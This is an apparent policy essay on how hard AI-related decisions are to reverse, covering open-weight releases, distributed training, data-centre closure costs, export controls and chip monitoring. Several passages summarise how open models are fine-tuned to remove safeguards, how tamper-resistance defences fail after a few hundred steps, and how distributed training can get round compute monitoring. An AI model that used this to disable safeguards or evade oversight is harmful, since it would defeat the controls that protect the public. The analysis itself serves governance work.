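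Firefox's developers sometimes publish a security fix in the browser's source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The developers could remove much of this danger by shortening the delay before an update reaches users. Until they do, a model that anyone can download makes the delay more dangerous.

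Other harms cannot be patched the way software can. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also count thousands of open text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning or more time to reason can also make a model more capable after its release, so a test on release day may miss part of what the release will eventually add.

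In September 2026, Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argued in a report that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, notes that both sides have commercial interests at stake. It also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restricting open models would harm innovation and liberty.

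Publishing a model can't be undone, unlike a restriction on publishing, which favours waiting when the model might add a serious danger. But in the meantime, companies and researchers lose the use of the model, and they may build on a competitor's open model instead.

### Safeguards built in before release

The developer of a closed model can screen requests, close accounts and update the model. With open weights, users can switch off any separate filter, so a lasting safeguard has to be built into the weights.

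One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by O'Brien, one of their co-authors, in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats and used less than 1% of the training computation. The filter also discarded many harmless documents. Another 2025 study found that an implementation of filtering did not work on gpt-oss, so the results seem to depend heavily on how the filtering is done. Filtering may also be poorly suited to preventing hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

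Filtering has another weakness. O'Brien's model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer, so a user with a search tool might replace some of the information the developer removed. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has directly tested in large models whether a filtered model with a search tool is as useful to an attacker as an unfiltered one.

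The other main approach is to train the model to resist tampering. Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack them, the best withstand only several hundred steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training examples might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how much bigger.

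The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in a November update that techniques for reducing the risks of open models were still immature. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Although such a test can't make a release reversible, it can reveal a problem while the developer still holds the only copies. Letting a limited group use the model first can do the same.

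A model's size also gives some protection, though not for long. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying them takes money and expertise. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

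### How long a capability stays under its developer's control

Keeping weights secret controls a capability only until somebody publishes an equally good model. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. The lag was about three months in an October 2025 estimate.

The lag in cyber capabilities is probably longer. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months.

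These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass. It found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap measured at four months would actually be nearly eight. But testers often use outside companies to run open models on private benchmarks, and those companies may run the models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

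AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The end of the lag can serve as the closing date in the earlier calculation. Suppose a hospital network needs 12 months to replace its vulnerable software. If the lag is six and a half months, the network has to start five and a half months before the closed model comes out, when the public may not know that the model exists. The developer would have to warn the network before launch, or the network would have to shorten its lead time.

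In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had measured. Open models lagged behind closed ones by six to seven months, so defenders had until October or November to prepare for open models of similar strength. If someone had stolen the weights, that preparation time could have ended within a day.

The lag also depends on a few companies' decisions to publish. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese developers as the global default for open models. If they stopped publishing, the lag would grow, but the American government can't order them to stop. The institute instead proposes giving American developers some protection from antitrust law if they publish capable models on a schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. Each model would then be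 checked before publication, which is irreversible, although the schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators to approve.

### Training across distant sites

A published training method is no easier to take back than released weights, and engineers can also apply it to future models. Its effects are slower, because using it still takes chips, data and skill.

Distributed training is one of the methods that matter most to a government that relies on a training compute threshold. It lets clusters at distant sites train a single model together. Normally, chips working on the same model exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In DiLoCo, a published family of methods, each site works alone for many steps before exchanging results with the others.

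Exchanging data less often can greatly reduce the bandwidth each site needs. If a site has to send 20 gigabytes per exchange and a step takes ten seconds, exchanging after every step requires a connection of 16 gigabits per second. Exchanging every hundred steps lowers that to 0.16 gigabits per second, which many offices have.

The method has worked at a moderate scale since at least November 2024, when the start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1. Computers on three continents trained this model of 10 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens:

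$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. That is about 1,700 times less than the $10^{26}$ operations in the hypothetical sale, and 100 of the chips in that sale could do it in 17 days. It should be read as a minimum, since Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups have continued to publish research on efficient distributed training.

Distributed training could bring the last date for acting much closer. In the earlier compute example, a dangerous model needed 100 times the compute that the largest unmonitored cluster could supply. If ten owners of such clusters pool them without losing efficiency, the model needs only 10 times what the pool can supply. With methods improving 3× a year, the closing date is then 2.1 years away instead of 4.2, and the last date to start extending monitoring is about seven months away instead of 2.7 years.

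Governments could still make the published method harder to use. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the models they could train. Governments could also monitor smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more owners. Internet providers could look for the regular exchanges of data between sites, though a competent group might disguise them.

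## Data centres and the services that come to depend on them

Engineers can switch off a data centre in an afternoon, whereas nobody can withdraw a published training method. But a shutdown is unlikely, because investors have put money into the data centre and because hospitals, banks or ministries may no longer be able to work without it. These two obstacles call for different remedies. A government can compensate investors, but money cannot quickly restore procedures that an office's staff have forgotten.

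### How long each part lasts

The parts of a data centre age at very different speeds.

| Part | Rough working life | Possible use if the AI work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 5 to 6 years | Other computing, at a much lower price |
| Building | 20 to 40 years | Ordinary cloud services, or storage |
| Grid connection | 40 years or more | Any large electricity user nearby |
| Gas power plant | 30 to 40 years | The public grid, if a line reaches it |

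The lifetime given for chips comes from company accounts. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of a server over six years, and Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. The other lifetimes are rules of thumb from the property and power industries, and AI may shorten some of them. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* cites a Bank of England warning that data centres may become outdated early if they can't support newer chips.

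Computing equipment wears out sooner than the rest of a data centre, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it makes up the large majority of the capital cost. If construction stopped tomorrow, most of the investment already made would therefore be worthless within about six years, and other customers could often take over what remained.

A power plant without a grid connection has one customer, the data centre it supplies. Chevron is building one for Microsoft, according to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). The owner of such a plant would lose nearly everything if the data centre closed, so it has a reason to oppose closure for decades.

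### Spending and debt

The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. A Financial Times count of the American companies' spending, made after first-quarter earnings, was higher, at about $725 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone.

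Companies borrow part of this money in ways that make the total hard to work out from their accounts. In a common arrangement, a separate company owns the data centre and borrows to build it. A technology company then leases the building or commits to buying computing capacity. Its payments service the debt, but the debt does not appear on the technology company's balance sheet.

A company called Beignet Investor issued $27.3 billion of debt for Meta's campus in Louisiana, which matures in 2049. If chips last six years, repaying the debt depends on tenants filling the building with about four generations of chips. Meta can leave much sooner, since it said when it announced the deal in 2025 that the leases had a first term of four years, with options to extend. If the leases end and the property is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta owes the investors a capped payment.

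A data centre can stay open even if its owner defaults on its debt. The lenders take the building or sell it cheaply, and a buyer who paid less has even less reason to close it. When Cyxtera, an American data-centre operator, entered court-supervised restructuring in June 2023, some of its lenders committed up to $200 million to fund operations, and the company reported that its platform ran without interruption. A collapse in AI investment would therefore slow construction but might close few existing data centres, so a government that wants them closed shouldn't count on a crash.

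### What it would cost to close one

An owner can't recover the purchase price of a data centre by closing it, so they keep it running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. A government that wants it closed earlier has to charge the owner for running it, ban its operation, or pay the owner to stop.

In *Assessing carbon lock-in* (2015), Peter Erickson and colleagues measured the strength of this kind of lock-in by the carbon price that would make it worthwhile to retire a plant or vehicle early. Suppose an existing coal plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, while new wind power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, including construction. The owner switches once the carbon price exceeds $30 a tonne. The researchers found that, globally, lock-in was greatest for coal plants, gas plants and oil-burning vehicles.

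The equivalent for a data centre could be a levy on each hour that a chip runs. If the data centre earns $R$ a year, costs $c$ to run and supplies $h$ chip-hours, the owner closes it when the levy exceeds

$$\ell = \frac{R-c}{h}.$$

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. In their baseline, electricity takes less than 5% of that. If all running costs together take 20%, or $480 million, the data centre has $1.92 billion a year left. At two kilowatts per chip, roughly the figure for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it holds 50,000 chips and supplies 438 million chip-hours a year. A levy would therefore have to reach about $4.38 per chip-hour to close the data centre. To do the same through electricity, a government would have to raise the price at least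 17-fold.

The levy falls quickly as the chips age. The table assumes that their revenue drops by 30% a year as better chips appear, while running costs stay the same.

| Year of the chips' life | Revenue ($ million) | Revenue minus running costs ($ million) | Levy that closes the data centre ($ per chip-hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 1,920 | 4.38 |
| 2 | 1,680 | 1,200 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 696 | 1.59 |
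| 4 | 823 | 343 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 576 | 96 | 0.22 |

In year six the chips no longer cover their running costs, and the owner has to replace them or stop. Suppose a new set costs $3 billion installed and would follow the same pattern as the old one. Ignoring interest and tax, a levy of about 66 cents would remove all the profit from buying it. If the government waits until the new chips are running, the levy has to be $4.38, nearly seven times as much. A buy-out also costs less later in the chips' life. Replacing the owner's lost earnings from one set would cost about $4.3 billion at the start of year one and $0.4 billion at the start of year four, though the owner would probably also want compensation for the sets it could no longer buy.

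These prices apply to one data centre at a time. If a government closed half the data centres in a country, customers would bid up the price of computing at the rest, and each of those would become more expensive to close. Computing work can also move abroad.

Restricting what the chips do is much cheaper than shutting them down. The agreement Barnett analyses would let people keep using existing models. If a government banned training at this data centre and the owner could still earn 90% as much from inference, the first-year loss would be $240 million instead of $1.92 billion.

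### The Texas pause

In 2026, Texas tried to slow the construction of new data centres. The state is due to host a quarter of America's planned AI infrastructure, according to a CNN figure quoted in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres applying to join the state's grid. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that he wanted details of their owners, financing, power and water use, and effects on nearby communities. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT, which operates the grid, responded the same day by postponing its first group study of large applicants and no longer giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres.

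Abbott could order the halt with two letters, but the regulator struggled to enforce its part. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the regulator suspended them and shut down its automated filing system. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reports that 17 permits were suspended.

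Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passed new protections. On 13 November, Abbott's office told the regulator that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. Permits resumed on 16 November after an eight-week pause. One of the first appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, and developers rushed to get permits before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. The rush resembles the stockpiling that Barnett warns of before a ban on advanced AI development.

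The pause on grid connections has lasted longer. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that the pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

It is hard to say how much construction the two pauses prevented. Walton's *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (2026) reported BloombergNEF's estimate that a fifth of planned American data centres could face delays. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) put the number of large data centres that could be delayed at about 300 and noted that the order didn't cover many other projects.

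The 1,800 stopped projects cited in many reports are requests to join the grid. They total 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand Texas has ever recorded. The chair of the utility commission had said in June that much of this demand would never arrive, and a pause has no effect on projects that nobody was going to build. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier of its study and excluded 373 projects with 302.2 gigawatts.

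Construction that had already started continued. Oracle said on 10 September that six of the eight buildings at the Abilene campus were finished. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, though Kern notes that Oracle hasn't confirmed this. Nancy Sims, a political scientist at the University of Houston quoted in La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*, said a governor can impose a moratorium on new data centres but can't freeze a project halfway through construction.

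Construction time also delays the effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American project needs about 24 months from approval to running chips. A four-month gap in approvals would therefore cause a gap in new capacity about two years later. Developers could fill part of that gap by building faster, since Abilene's first phase took only 13 months.

The grid pause may also make later control harder by encouraging developers to generate their own electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American electricity price to open a year sooner. Texas has plenty of gas, and Tom's Hardware reports that some developers are already building their own power supply. A 2025 state law requires large new grid customers to accept being cut off in an emergency, so the state can stop their supply without going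 to court. It can't do this to a data centre that never joins the grid.

Texas shows that a government can stop new approvals within a day, even in a state that has courted the industry. Democrats and Republicans both fought local projects, which fits Jedlička's expectation that harm will provoke resistance. But interests in favour of the projects are growing too. Oracle representatives have said that Abilene's city government will collect about $30 million a year from the campus, even after a tax reduction. Tenants in the city, meanwhile, face rents that have risen by nearly 50%.

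### Use and dependence

Surveys usually count the organisations that use AI, but an organisation can use a tool every day without depending on it. Internet Policy Review reports that 86% of UK financial firms told the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that they use AI, for example to detect fraud. In England, about half of NHS trusts have access to AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays. These figures do not measure how many firms or trusts would struggle without the tools.

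In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to running America's power grid and protecting its communications networks. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. They want safeguards now, before it becomes "difficult and prohibitively costly" to undo mistakes. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

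The comparison is useful because utilities made those connections gradually, and probably few ever made a single decision to depend on the internet. It gives a reason to expect dependence on AI but doesn't measure how much there is today. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* says there is limited visibility of where operators use AI and how dependent on it they are becoming, and no widely used method for assessing the effect on resilience. RAND Europe is developing one with AISI, based mainly on evidence from energy and water. Until such a method exists, nobody can say with much confidence whether a whole sector has passed a soft point of no return.

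### How to test one service

A single organisation can find out much more about itself. Imagine a hospital whose radiologists read 1,000 X-rays a day with an AI tool and believe they could read 700 without it. The hospital could start by checking whether they still read any X-rays without the tool. The figure of 700 is a measurement if they read a sample that way every week, but a guess if they last did so four years ago.

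The hospital also needs to know whether its present staff can do the work without the AI tool. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, distinguishes human override from operational fallback. Radiologists who may overrule the tool provide an override, but they provide a fallback only if they can still find a tumour when the tool is off. An override alone can satisfy safety rules that require a human in the loop.

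Staff numbers matter as well as skill. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) observes that this advice now looks premature. If hospitals had followed it, they would be missing a decade of new radiologists, and replacements would need about five years of specialist training in Britain.

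The next question is whether the service can cope with the disruption for as long as a switch would take. If the tool fails for ten days, the hospital builds up a backlog of 3,000 X-rays. If it can read 1,100 a day once the tool returns, clearing the backlog takes another 30 days. That may be tolerable if doctors can pick out the urgent cases. If the tool never returns, the backlog grows by 300 a day until the hospital finds more readers, so a hospital that can withstand a temporary outage may still depend on the tool too much to give it up permanently.

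Mail & Guardian suggests that control rooms should occasionally rehearse with part of their AI switched off, so that operators learn which decisions slow down and which operations have to stop. An afternoon's exercise won't show what happens in the third week, when people are tired and the backlog has grown. A hospital that wants to know how it would cope without AI permanently needs longer trials, or at least records from real outages.

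Even a service that passes all these tests may fail when many others need help at the same time. Ten hospitals might each plan to hire the same 20 agency radiologists. American states had a similar problem at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when 24 million workers lost their jobs. Many state benefit systems ran on COBOL, a programming language that few newcomers learn, and states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep payments going. RAND proposes a standing reserve of critical workers, with paid training places, regular recertification and drills. It concedes that such a reserve will look unproductive until somebody needs it, which makes it easy to cut when budgets are tight.

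### When a provider's money runs out

A provider's financial failure can test how much its customers depend on it, because the service may disappear whether or not they are ready. In October 2022, a court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, which hosted data and software for British public bodies. The Cabinet Office provided £20 million in working capital and agreed to cover some of the liquidator's costs. By February 2023, UKCloud had shut down and its customers had moved to other suppliers, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services.

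The lead time was about four months, and the customers met it because the government paid to keep the old service running meanwhile. Internet Policy Review calls the risk a continuity-funding gap, the amount by which the cost of keeping, moving or safely closing a service exceeds the money people can lawfully use in time. If the customers could have coped for only two weeks without UKCloud, £20 million arriving in the third week would have been too late to prevent harm.

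AI services may be harder to move than ordinary cloud services. A customer leaving a proprietary AI service can take its data but not the model, whereas an ordinary cloud customer can take both its data and its software. The replacement model may behave differently, so a hospital might have to test it before using it on patients. The customer may also have no contract with whoever decides whether the service survives. For example, a clinic could buy from a software company that rents a model from a developer, which rents computing from a data centre financed by lenders unknown to the clinic.

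### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Governments have also ordered the removal of infrastructure that was working well. In 2020, the United States and the United Kingdom decided that equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei was too great a security risk to keep in parts of their phone networks. The US decision also covered equipment from ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
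|---|---|---|
| Early cost estimate | $1.8 billion (2020) | Up to £2 billion, and a delay to 5G of two to three years (2020) |
| Later estimate | $4.98 billion (2022) | None comparable |
| Who pays | The federal government, mainly for smaller carriers | The operators |
| Deadline | One year from a carrier's first payment, with extensions | End of 2027 for 5G networks |

Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020. In July 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, found that this covered only about 40% of approved claims. Congress didn't authorise the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024, 29 months later. In the meantime, some rural carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks, and the FCC kept extending deadlines, in some cases into 2025 and beyond. The largest part of this delay came from the wait for funding,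 which an engineer's estimate of how long it takes to replace a mast would not have included.

Britain banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020, then gave them seven more years to remove what they had. Operators could therefore replace much of it when it was due for renewal anyway, which costs far less than scrapping new equipment. The data centre in the example is cheapest to close just before it needs new chips for the same reason. The final deadline is a year away, but BT missed an intermediate one, for the central part of the networks, even after the government postponed it from January to December 2023.

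Both countries' experience shows that a government can reverse an infrastructure choice even when doing so has become expensive, if it has years to do it and is willing to pay more than planned. The American cost estimate grew 2.7-fold in two years. But operators could buy equipment that did the same job from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. The removal is therefore a good precedent for replacing one AI supplier with another, but a poor one for giving up AI in a service where nothing else can do the work.

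### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users complained about its withdrawal. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI removed the model as planned. Developers could still use versions of it through OpenAI's programming interface for some time afterwards.

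OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice before the second attempt, after giving none before the first in August. By then it had spent six months adjusting the newer models, partly in response to complaints that they were colder, and most people had switched to them. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so those who hadn't switched may still have numbered in the hundreds of thousands, but they were too few to make the company reverse its decision.

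A failed attempt at reversal is therefore weak evidence that a soft point has passed, at least until somebody has tried again with more notice and a better substitute. The success in February is also weak evidence about society's dependence on AI. OpenAI had a commercial interest in moving people to its newer models, and most users who lost GPT-4o switched to another chatbot, often from the same company. Their reliance on chatbots may have grown during those six months.

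A harder test would be to withdraw chatbots without offering a substitute. Italy came close in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the data-protection regulator. The country managed without it, but ChatGPT was four months old and few organisations had rebuilt their work around it.

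## Governance measures that are themselves hard to undo

Italy's block on ChatGPT had few lasting effects. OpenAI made changes the regulator had asked for, and Italians regained access. Other attempts to restrain AI may have more lasting effects, so a government should state the same five items for them as for a sale of chips.

Repealing a rule restores the old law but does not by itself undo the rule's effects. Undoing them means bringing back the suppliers, habits and skills that people had before the rule, and the official who signs the repeal usually has no power over those.

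### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025 to manage the spread of advanced chips. The rule left close allies almost unrestricted, capped exports to most other countries and kept exports to China blocked. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

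The Diffusion Rule formally remained in place for another 18 months. BIS had said it would not enforce the rule, as National Law Review notes, but did not rescind it until November 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips. That new rule is stricter in one respect. WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice the new threshold of computing power without a licence, as a low-volume order.

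The episode shows that a government can stop applying a rule almost as soon as it decides to, but it is poor evidence about how hard it is to undo a rule's effects, because this rule can't have had many. BIS never enforced it, according to BIS's own text quoted in The Vanguard USA, and the administration dropped it before anyone had to comply.

### Did export controls build up China's chip industry?

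The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, long enough to change behavior. If the controls have helped Huawei grow, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues, lifting them would let Nvidia sell there again, but it wouldn't close the factories built in the meantime or bring back the customers Nvidia lost.

Chinese output has grown. The revenue figures below are from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei's shipment figures are from UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, and the total for all Chinese vendors is from DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*. The last row is an estimate from *China's AI Chip Deficit* by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

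| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's revenue from AI chips | $7.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Huawei's AI chip shipments | about 750,000 | about 1.5 million |
| High-end AI chips from all Chinese vendors | about 900,000 | 2.12 million |
| Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% |

Huawei is selling far more chips but still falling behind, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. CFR's percentages may even overstate Huawei's position, since they assume it makes two million chips in 2026. Epoch AI also puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia this year.

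DIGITIMES gives Chinese vendors about 13% of the world market, which sounds much higher, but it apparently counts chips rather than computing power. UDN reports that Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's. If every Chinese chip did a quarter of the work of a foreign one, 13% of the chips would supply

$$\frac{0.13 \times 0.25}{0.13 \times 0.25 + 0.87} \approx 3.6\%$$

of the computing power.

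None of this shows that the controls caused the growth. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. Some of Huawei's early output also wasn't Chinese-made. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from TSMC in Taiwan, in breach of the controls. Together, the dies could supply as much computing power as about a million Nvidia H100s.

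Better evidence comes from what happened when Washington relaxed the controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China. In May, the United States approved sales of the H200 to ten large Chinese companies, but Forkast reports that the deals stalled awaiting clearance from Beijing. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report on remarks by Huawei's Eric Xu, the small batches Nvidia shipped brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

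According to ServerNews, the American offer came too late. Washington had banned a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, earlier in 2025, and Chinese officials responded by pushing companies towards domestic suppliers. UDN reports that the officials privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, and that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called big AI users traitors if they refused Chinese chips.

This is fairly strong evidence that the United States can't restore the trade by itself. It is weaker evidence that the trade is permanently lost, because a Chinese government policy blocked the sales, and the government could change it. Xu concedes that Huawei can't meet demand even inside China, so many customers would presumably buy from Nvidia if the government let them.

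The software may be harder to win back. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with the Chinese developer DeepSeek before it released its V4 model in April 2026, and DeepSeek did not give Nvidia the same early access. DeepSeek has since published tools that make Huawei's chips easier for other developers to use. This is an example of the increasing returns that Arthur's model describes.

Factories could also outlast the controls. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their monthly output of advanced wafers (the silicon discs they cut into chips) from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. If they succeed, most of the money will be sunk, and the owners will have little reason to stop production.

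But American controls also make that plan harder to carry out. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that if it can use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China also lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and analysts cited by UDN think it will need at least ten years to match the ones in use today. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expects the shortage of capacity to ease in about five years.

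The controls on chips have probably moved Chinese demand to Huawei sooner, and the controls on memory and machinery have limited how much of that demand Huawei can meet. Repealing all of them together would remove that limit, but the demand would stay with Huawei. A government that wanted to slow China's chip industry could therefore be worse off after repeal than if it had kept the controls or never imposed them.

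### Wiretaps built into the telephone network

Some measures leave equipment behind. In 1994, the US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because the FBI feared that digital telephone exchanges would make wiretaps impossible. The act requires telephone companies to design networks that let them intercept a customer's calls when a court orders it. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the requirement to broadband providers and some internet telephone services.

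In autumn 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecoms companies. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said in November that the hackers had stolen call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

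The two agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and carriers would have had call records to steal even without CALEA. A Greek case shows the danger more directly. In 2004 and 2005, somebody activated the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The supplier's software contained these functions even though Vodafone hadn't bought the full wiretapping product.

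CALEA still serves its original purpose, since courts still order wiretaps, but it has spread well beyond the telephone exchanges it was written for and would now be difficult to remove. Congress could repeal the act with one vote, but the interception functions would stay in the equipment until someone took them out, and manufacturers build similar functions for other countries that require them.

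The safeguards were much easier to remove. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against intruders. That November, under a new chairman, it withdrew the ruling. Throughout, carriers were still required to be able to intercept calls.

### Which kinds of chip monitoring carry the same risk

How much of this applies to AI chips depends on what the monitoring can do. An attacker who broke into the server behind a ping-based location check would learn roughly where the chips are, which could help a thief or a saboteur. The attacker could not read a customer's data or stop the chips from working.

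A remote off switch is far more dangerous, because anyone who stole its keys could shut down every chip the switch controls, including those in hospitals and power companies. Monitoring software that can inspect what a chip is computing resembles a wiretap even more closely, especially if it runs with high privileges and accepts remote updates. The danger is greater if all chips share one design or one set of keys, because a single break-in then affects them all.

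Nvidia made this argument in August 2025, when it said its chips had no kill switches or back doors and never should, because hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected back doors in the H20. Even a harmless location check could add to such suspicions and give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei.

Advocates of chip monitoring reply that on-chip governance mechanisms don't require hidden monitoring or insecure back doors. Researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued this in 2024 and added that leading AI chips already contain much of the necessary technology. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already track chips, so some of the risk exists whether or not Congress acts.

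The reply works well for location checks but less well for the measures that may follow them. Because a chip's location doesn't reveal its use, an agreement like the one Barnett analyses would require closer monitoring inside the data centre. The FCC extended CALEA to broadband by interpreting the existing act, which suggests that an agency can widen such a requirement without new legislation.

One advantage of chips over telephone networks is that owners replace them every few years. If intruders have a 1% chance each year of taking over a monitoring system, the chance of at least one takeover is about 5% over five years and 18% over twenty. If a government repeals its monitoring law and manufacturers stop fitting the mechanism, most of the monitored chips will be gone within about six years. The mechanism will last much longer if each new generation of chips has to include it, as each new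 generation of telephone equipment did.

### Measures that concentrate authority

A single national AI project would put the leading developers' work under one management, probably the government's. Officials would then have one set of model weights to guard and one organisation to tell to stop. But the country would lose its independent developers and outsiders who know enough to challenge the project's safety claims.

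American nuclear policy suggests that a legal monopoly would be easier to undo than the institutions such a project creates. Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear reactors in 1946 and ended it in 1954 by letting private companies own them. Los Alamos, the laboratory founded in 1943 to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, still designs nuclear weapons more than eighty years later.

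Splitting up an AI project might be technically easier than splitting up most organisations, because each successor could have a full copy of the model. But it could be politically harder, because the officials making the decision would depend on the project for advice about the danger, and perhaps for national defence.

An international body with enforcement powers can be easier to leave than to change. A state can withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, but changing who holds power within an institution may require the consent of those who hold it. The UN Security Council has had the same five permanent seats since 1945, and each permanent member can veto an amendment to the UN Charter. A body that decided who may run large training clusters could similarly preserve the balance of power from the year it was founded.

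Weakening the body to avoid this would also be risky, because if it can't act against a state that breaks the agreement, the result may be a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw.

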